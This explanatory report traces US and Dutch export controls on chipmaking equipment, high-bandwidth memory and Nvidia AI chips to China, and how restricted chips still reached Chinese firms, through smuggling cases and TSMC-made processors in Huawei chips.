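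The Dutch rules took effect on September 1. They didn't name China either, but Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* said it was no secret that Chinese orders would probably be refused. In lithography, the rules covered the NXT:2000i and later DUV models, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). They left out the NXT:1980i series, the most important machines for 7nm production. ASML did not expect a material effect on its finances, partly because the rules covered so few models. The US government was reportedly not satisfied.

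Chinese customers also had time to buy the machines that the rules did cover. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, then licensed ASML to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models to China for the rest of the year (Ma, *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year-end*, 2023). ASML expected to get essentially no such licenses from January 1, 2024 (TMTPost, *ASML*, 2023). Shortly before that date, about nine months after announcing its plans, the government revoked part of the license. This affected the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i and a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

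### Overlay accuracy and the older DUV machines

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that the Dutch had left out. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) identifies these machines by overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern over one it has already printed. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning. BIS couldn't easily single out the machines by the finest lines they print, because several generations of immersion machines use the same light and similar lenses.

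The rule sets overlay limits at 1.50nm and 2.4nm. ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4nm, is below the first limit, and its NXT:1980Di, at 1.6nm, is between the two. The table shows which government's license mainly determined whether ASML could ship each group of machines to China.

| Overlay | ASML models | From November 2023 | From September 7, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | Dutch license for any buyer | Dutch license for any buyer |
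| More than 1.50nm, up to 2.4nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | US license for advanced factories only | Dutch license for any buyer |

To reach the second group, BIS cut the American-content threshold to zero for machines that would help make advanced chips, so any controlled American content brought such an ASML machine under US law. After talks with US officials, ASML said the rule affected "a limited number of advanced production facilities." A Chinese factory that made only 28nm chips could still buy an NXT:1980i.

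The US requirement did not apply if the exporting country had put the same machine on its own control list. The Dutch government did this in September 2024. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a "technical change" that would not affect its finances, because it would now apply for licenses to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The Dutch requirement covers more buyers than the American one did, but the government decides on applications case by case and said it was not imposing a ban.

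The October 2023 rule added etching, cleaning and heat-treatment machines to the control list, along with equipment for EUV masks. BIS also corrected some of its 2022 entries. One commenter pointed out that an entry for machines "capable of" a certain tungsten process seemed to cover equipment that factories had used to make 90nm chips for more than two decades. BIS narrowed the entry and in many places replaced "capable of" with "designed for." It dropped another entry because that entry also covered machines for older chips.

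A commenter doubted that BIS could control what happened to machines after they reached China. BIS replied that, among other safeguards, equipment companies typically have staff at their customers' factories. This answer was weaker, because BIS's own 2022 rule had led American companies to withdraw many of those staff from the advanced factories.

### What China bought in the meantime

Sales of chipmaking equipment in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. These figures include machines for foreign-owned factories and machines made in China, so they exceed Chinese companies' purchases from abroad.

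ASML's annual reports show a steeper rise. Its sales to China grew from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 36% |

Some of this growth had causes other than a rush to beat the controls. ASML filled a backlog of Chinese orders when customers elsewhere delayed theirs, and Chinese companies were building many factories for older chips. But the fastest growth came after the allies had announced their plans, and a machine delivered in 2023 can work for many years. China's share will probably fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

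### The package of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. Among the largest were the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and ACM Research, according to Silicon UK's *US Announces New Export Controls On China’s Chip Sector*. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives two aims: to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

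BIS listed so many toolmakers because of the second aim. If Naura could replace Applied Materials, American controls on deposition machines would lose their effect. The listings also met a request from companies, which had complained that each seller had to work out for itself which Chinese factories made advanced chips.

The new controls divide machines into two groups, as BIS had done since 2022. Machines useful only for advanced chips need a license for export to anywhere in China. A much larger group, which can make both older and advanced chips, needs one only for certain buyers or uses. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says that BIS chose many of the newly controlled machine types to make multi-patterning harder. SMIC's 7nm process depends on multi-patterning.

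### A chip inside the machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies were still buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules to extend controls to this equipment. One covers advanced equipment bound for anywhere in China, and the other covers a longer list of equipment for organizations that BIS had marked with a new footnote on the Entity List. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), nine newly listed organizations and seven existing entries have this footnote.

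Suppose a South Korean company builds a deposition machine with no American parts, but the machine contains a small control chip that a foundry in Taiwan etched with an American machine. Under the new rules, that chip is enough to bring the whole deposition machine under US law. Modern chipmaking equipment can't run without chips, and BIS tells sellers to presume that any chip they find inside was made with American equipment.

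CSIS thought the rules could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment made by any company in the world. Even a Chinese machine with only Chinese chips would have been covered in 2024, because Chinese foundries used American equipment. The rules work through companies in the United States and allied countries, which have much more to lose from breaking American law than Chinese companies do. The US government did not expect Chinese companies to obey the rules.

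The tighter controls also closed the gap that had let American toolmakers ship some foreign-built machines to China without a license. According to CSIS, they made clear that US law covers equipment an American company makes abroad, for example in Malaysia.

BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most other EU countries. Equipment shipped from these countries generally doesn't need a US license under the new rules, unless the seller or its parent company is based in China or another restricted country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not exempt. CSIS reports that US officials hoped the lack of an exemption would encourage South Korea to adopt matching controls, but the South Korean government might prefer to let Washington take the blame, to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation.

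The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands left a large gap. BIS justified it by saying that the exempt governments have the authority to control important equipment, but they might not use it. A Japanese company could still ship an ordinary etching machine from Japan to a listed Chinese factory if Japan's own rules allowed it, while an American competitor needed a US license. Officials told CSIS that the measures against multi-patterning would be most effective if allies adopted them too.

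### High-bandwidth memory

The December package also included the first control on HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need, that applied to all of China. Before then, most Chinese companies could buy it freely. The August 2020 rule already required a license for sales to Huawei, but CSIS says Huawei was still getting HBM for its AI chips from the main foreign makers, most notably Samsung.

BIS measures HBM by bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can deliver each second divided by its area. A limit on speed alone would have let designers use more stacks that were each smaller and slower. Any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter needs a license for export to China. All HBM in production at the time exceeded this limit.

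For example, a typical stack of HBM2, an older generation, delivers 256 GB/s and covers about 92 square millimeters, a density of about 2.8 GB/s per square millimeter. Each stack in Nvidia's H100 delivers about 670 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, a density of about 6.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter can qualify for an exception. The seller must come from the United States or certain allied countries, and the company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. CSIS says the buyer can't use it for AI chips. HBM2 can therefore still reach China for other purposes, but newer generations can't qualify. BIS presumes it will deny license applications for Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, and approve those for foreign-owned companies in China.

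The control covers HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the South Korean companies also use American equipment. It doesn't cover HBM that a manufacturer has already joined to a processor. BIS instead checks whether the combined product exceeds its limits for AI chips, so HBM could still enter China in a product below those limits.

The rules also changed the definition of advanced DRAM, the type of memory chip that makes up an HBM stack. The old limit of 18nm half-pitch did not account for how compactly a manufacturer arranged its memory cells or how many layers it stacked. BIS replaced it with limits on the area of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the factory controls by stacking older DRAM into HBM.

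### Connected buildings and suspicious customers

BIS still treated each building as a separate factory, but it now warned sellers that if one of two physically connected buildings makes advanced chips, they must assume the other does too unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a company to order a machine for a 28nm line and then move it to an advanced line in the connected building, but it doesn't address machines moved to a factory elsewhere.

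CSIS's industry sources said that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had set up networks of shell companies and partners to deceive American exporters. BIS also told sellers to be suspicious if a new customer shared senior managers with a listed company, or asked for a machine the seller had originally adapted for such a company. Another warning sign was a distributor ordering equipment that the manufacturer normally installs itself, since the distributor could hardly be the final user.

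Sellers also had to consider how a machine had reached China before they agreed to repair it. If they suspected that someone had imported it without a required license or modified it to make more advanced chips, they had to resolve that suspicion first. These warnings can help an honest company notice a problem, but BIS has only a few hundred employees to deal with companies that evade the rules.

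BIS also tried to preserve some sales of older equipment through a new exception, which let suppliers ship less advanced machines to certain listed factories that were not making advanced chips. The supplier had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the factory was still using the machine for older chips. Only one listed organization qualified at first. BIS could have used similar reporting for SMIC's 28nm factories years earlier.

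### South Korean factories in China and new Dutch controls

In October 2023 BIS gave Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China open-ended permission to receive American equipment. In August 2025 it announced that this permission would end on December 31. BIS said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. It then approved supplies for 2026 under an annual license.

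This control differed from those on SMIC because the factories' owners were companies from an allied country and the US government did not want to close the factories. An annual license lets BIS check what the factories are installing. It also makes planning hard for the companies, because a new production line takes longer than a year to build and pay for.

The Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection machines to its list from April 1, 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes the extension as covering "a very limited number of technologies". These machines matter for multi-patterning because engineers must find and correct small errors after each step. The government amended its equipment rules again that November, according to *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) in the Staatscourant, the official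 gazette.

### The dispute over parts and servicing

A ban on new sales does not affect machines already in Chinese factories, and Chinese companies bought a great many in 2023 and 2024. Supporters of stricter controls therefore want to cut off spare parts, software updates and repairs. Dutch and Japanese engineers can still provide much of this support in China's advanced factories.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls on their companies' machines, according to Faisal. It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already installed in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes the bill as barring ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, and reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

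SMIC's progress suggests that a servicing ban may have a limited effect. The company lost American support in 2022 and still moved from its N+2 process to the denser N+3. But it kept Dutch and Japanese support, so its progress doesn't show what would happen if it lost all foreign support. A ban would probably hurt most in lithography, because ASML's engineers know how to maintain machines that no Chinese company can yet replace.

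Chinese toolmakers can use imported parts to build machines that the United States refuses to sell, so BIS has restricted these parts since 2022. It argued in 2023 that the controls on advanced factories would become obsolete if China could make its own equipment. In December 2024 it clarified that the restriction also covers a listed American part that another company first builds into a foreign component for a Chinese toolmaker.

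American and allied toolmakers also buy parts from suppliers in China, and sending those suppliers designs or materials could require a license. BIS gave the toolmakers a temporary exemption for less sensitive items in 2023 and later extended it to the end of 2026, so they had time to find suppliers elsewhere.

The industry's main objection is that controls imposed by the United States alone encourage foreign companies to "design out" American parts. American suppliers then lose sales while China still gets the machines. Many of the 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule made a version of this argument. The December 2024 rules weaken the objection for machines from countries such as South Korea, because even a machine without American parts contains chips made with American equipment. They don't weaken it for machines shipped from Japan or the Netherlands. For American toolmakers, the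 objection is as much a reason to have allies adopt the controls as to relax them.

The Dutch government told Politico that a US bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government cited both sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The Dutch have accepted several rounds of controls since 2019, but each time their government kept the power to decide on individual sales.

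At the end of November 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and argued that it would damage American interests as well. He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

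## How have the limits on AI chip sales to China changed?

ASML could keep selling machines to China after October 2022 because it was Dutch, but Nvidia was bound by the US rule as an American company, so it redesigned its chips. The rule covered only chips that reached both of its thresholds, 4,800 for computing power and 600 GB/s for the data rate to other chips, so Nvidia had to keep a chip below only one of them.

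### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was the A100 with a link to other chips of 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800, which followed in 2023, was the more powerful H100 with its link cut from 900 GB/s to 400. In the number formats that AI developers use, both chips calculated as fast as the originals.

Nvidia couldn't set the H800's link to other chips at 599 GB/s, because BIS added up the speeds of all of a chip's connections. The H800 also has a connection to the rest of the server that carries up to 128 GB/s, which brought its total to about 528 GB/s.

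The slower link made training somewhat less efficient, because a chip waiting for results from other chips does no work. But engineers can arrange the work so that a chip calculates while its data is in transit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. The slower link mattered even less for inference (running a finished model), which often takes only a few chips.

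### The October 2023 thresholds

In a rule issued on October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the condition on link speed. It kept the computing power score, now under the name total processing performance (TPP), with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP therefore equals the advertised speed times the number length, as in the earlier calculation for the A100.

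A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged designers to sell several small chips in place of a large one. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is measured in square millimeters and includes only processor silicon with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large piece of cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

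The two measures together sorted data center chips into tiers.

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller needed for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping |
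| All other combinations | | Nothing |

If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, the seller would still need a license for each one. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimeters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit.

BIS was more lenient with chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Those with a TPP below 4,800 needed neither a license nor a notice, so companies could still sell gaming and workstation cards below that threshold to China.

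### The H20

The A800 and H800 were far above the new limits. Nvidia replaced them with three chips, each just under a different limit. The L2, a small chip, had a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2. The H20, the most important of the three, did 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the computing power turned off, so its density was only 2.9.

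BIS had not limited memory speed, and it no longer limited the speed of links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s link speed as the H100 and faster memory, at 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350 GB/s.

Inference depends heavily on memory speed. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. If those take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 at most 48 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user slightly faster than the H100, even though it was a weakened version of that chip. The H100 was much better for training and for serving many users at once, because both need a lot of calculation each time the chip reads its memory.

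In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip with equally fast memory or links, even though the H20 was below every published threshold. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. At roughly $12,000 each, that would be more than 350,000 chips.

### A share for the government

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed itself about three months later. BIS began issuing H20 licenses, and in August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of the proceeds from certain AI chips they sold in China. AMD's chip under this arrangement was the MI308, its own reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market.

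It wasn't clear how the government could lawfully collect the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August, Nvidia said the government had still not published a regulation to put the 15% into effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials were also concerned that the administration seemed to be trading export controls for revenue and trade concessions, when past administrations had refused to bargain with China over them.

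The licenses produced few sales. Nvidia said a few Chinese customers had received them, but it sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. In the next quarter, H20 sales came to about $50 million, perhaps 4,000 chips, according to VectorShift. It attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025).

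### The rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the new licensing policy as a follow-up to that announcement.

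The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The table compares five chips against those limits, using manufacturers' advertised speeds for 16-bit calculations without sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
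|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

In 2022, BIS set the limit just below the A100. This time it set the limit less than 1% above the MI325X, which the rule names as an example of a chip that qualifies. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the level at which the United States began refusing sales in 2022.

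Sellers still need a license for each of these chips. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the computing power it sends to China and Macau in that product will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers
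- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm the chip's specifications
- the buyer is not a military user, keeps the chips physically secure, and screens anyone who rents computing time on them.

The 50% cap is looser than it may sound, because it counts American shipments from the product's launch onward. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send 500,000 to China straight away. The cap also ends the contest over product design, at least for chips in this range, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore an export limit of zero.

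The certification about factory capacity is harder to check. Nvidia said in November 2025 that cloud companies had bought all the chips it could supply, and it named foundry capacity among the constraints. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a wafer used for one could often have gone to the other. BIS says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate, but does not say how it will do so.

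Only exports from the United States get case-by-case review. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if Nvidia wants to ship an H200 directly from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data center in a third country. The chips therefore have to travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing before going to China.

This detour also lets the government collect its share, which Trump had raised to 25% for the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

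### How many H200s China received

From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the number of H200s is probably somewhat lower.

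The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Being on that list doesn't by itself bar a company under the January rule, which defines military end users separately, but the approvals show how much depends on BIS's judgment in each case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

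Far fewer chips arrived. Kessler told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "very few shipments," according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which is less than the committee's figure for Tencent, and adds that most of the allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

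Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason.

Nvidia didn't say how many chips that was, but if it charged between $25,000 and $38,000 per chip, it sold roughly 63,000 to 96,000. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, judging by prices in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), or about $38,000 per chip including the rest of the server. The estimate fits reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

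Nvidia's $2.4 billion figure is hard to reconcile with what two people told Reuters, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the sources may have the number wrong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China when it licenses AI chips, so any H200s there should already have cleared the US controls.

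By late 2026, the United States had probably licensed several hundred thousand H200s for China, but the mainland had received only tens of thousands through licensed sales. The American license was no longer the main obstacle to selling these chips there that year.

### A rush for weaker cards

Chinese companies could also buy less powerful Nvidia products. In 2025 Nvidia offered them the RTX 6000D, a Blackwell-generation workstation card with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Reuters reported that the memory delivered 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit BIS had introduced that April. Chinese companies showed little interest because they hoped Washington would allow something better, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

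A year later they were less selective, and by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a newer workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. Orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter. Nvidia planned to start commercial deliveries in early 2027 but could make at most 3 million cards that year for the whole world. One source said it had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of their orders. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate real demand.

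### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

Supporters of sales argue that the chips keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also use its software, CUDA, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting code and retraining engineers. Nvidia's sales also take business from Huawei, leaving it with less money and fewer customers to help it find faults. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, complained that the controls had cut the company's share of China's AI chip market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

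The dependence argument holds only if Chinese companies are free to buy American chips and trust that they can keep buying them. Neither has been true. The Congressional Research Service points out that Beijing already wants self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones catch up. American policy has also been erratic. Sales of the H20 to China were legal in 2024, blocked in April 2025 and legal again that summer. A Chinese company that relies on Nvidia has to expect another reversal, so it has good reason to prepare for Huawei's chips even while it buys Nvidia's.

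Supporters also say that sales in China pay for American research. Huang estimated that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, a large amount even for Nvidia. Actual H200 sales were much smaller. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue that Nvidia had forecast for that quarter, and the forecast included no data center chip revenue from China. Nvidia's research doesn't depend on these sales at their present size.

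Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers' biggest shortage is computing power, and that the United States would be supplying it. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that if Nvidia could sell freely, China's Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race." The expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programs. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to selling "potentially millions of chips" that were generations ahead of what China could make.

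Prices support the claim that computing power is scarce. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan. The licensed volume was also large compared with Chinese production. In six months, BIS approved more than four times as many chips as Kessler had thought Huawei could make in all of 2025.

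Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can both cite the rush for the RTX PRO 5500. It shows that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products after years of controls, as supporters would hope. It also shows that Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand, so each extra American chip probably adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. For now the opponents have the stronger case, because they are right about the shortage, while the benefits of Chinese dependence on American chips would take years to appear and Beijing is working to prevent them. If Chinese factories could meet the demand, a ban would achieve much less, and Nvidia's lost sales would be harder to justify.

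### Blackwell and Congress

Trump left Blackwell chips out of the December 2025 decision, and the B200 far exceeds the limits in the January rule. BIS also bars the more powerful B300. Weaker Blackwell chips, such as the RTX 6000D, are legal, so the restrictions depend on a chip's performance rather than its generation.

Many members of Congress want to write limits into law. On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's bill on AI chip exports, despite White House opposition, as Roll Call (2026) reported. A text that Mast proposed in June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), listed chips by memory bandwidth, starting at 1,400 GB/s, as well as by TPP and performance density. Those limits would cover the H20 and the H200. In July, Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, got a related bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the annual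 defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

After Mast's committee released the license data in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions were necessary (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*). But on December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to add three export control bills to the defense bill. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia already can't sell those chips to China, so the ban would mainly stop the president from approving them, as he approved the H20 and H200.

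## How have restricted chips and computing power still reached Chinese firms?

Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwell servers in mainland China, but by October 2026 sellers there were quoting prices for them. Smugglers bring in some restricted chips. Huawei got many AI processors made by TSMC because a TSMC customer had ordered them under its own name. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have bought chips outside China. Many Chinese developers rent computing time in countries where the chips are legal.

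Smuggling chips and supplying Huawei were always against US law. But the rules on subsidiaries were in doubt for about a year, and renting computing power was legal until November 2026.

### Smuggled chips

Criminal cases give the most concrete figures. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two others with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege, but have not yet proved, that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of servers went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At about $38,000 per chip, the price of H200 servers in China in late 2025, $510 million would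 buy roughly 13,000 chips.

In an earlier Texas case, which the department announced in December 2025, a businessman pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Singapore has prosecuted a separate group. In July 2026 it charged four companies over servers that went to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips, and seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). In November it charged a fifth person, a company director who faces 41 counts over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, they held about 7,300 in total. The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such. Prosecutors therefore have to show that someone lied to a supplier, whether or not the chips reached China.

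Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can observe most of this trade directly.

The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. At $38,000 per chip, that is about 26,000 chips, or a little over 100,000 a year. This estimate is within the think tank's range, but the true number may be lower because smugglers probably charged more per chip.

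Smugglers brought more AI chips into mainland China in 2024 than Nvidia's licensed H200 sales did in 2026 if the median estimate is about right, but smuggling was a minor source if the low estimate is right. The evidence so far doesn't show which is closer, though the American cases alone suggest that a total of 10,000 chips is too low for 2025.

### The TSMC processors inside Huawei's AI chips

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI chips, and found that TSMC had made the processor inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The design matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

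Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these processors and that Huawei had them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters the figure was nearly 3 million.

Huawei's next AI chip, the 910C, combines two of these processors. Two million would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter failed during packaging, as CSIS assumed. The lower figure is nearly four times the most that Kessler, the head of BIS, thought Huawei could make in 2025. TechInsights was still finding processors made by TSMC when it examined the 910C that year. Counts of Ascend chips therefore overstate what Chinese factories produce unless they exclude chips with TSMC-made processors.

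US law already required a license for these sales, but only if TSMC knew the chips were for Huawei. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made an AI processor for any company based in China, given the risk that the processor would end up with a restricted buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it has a specific reason to think otherwise. For example, BIS may have approved the designer, or the foundry or a trusted packaging company may have confirmed that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit lets ordinary phone processors through but stops large AI chips such as the H100, which has 80 billion.

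The new presumption puts the burden on the foundry, which is best placed to notice a problem because it can measure a chip even if it can't tell who will end up using it. But the presumption came after Huawei had received its processors, which BIS can't recover.

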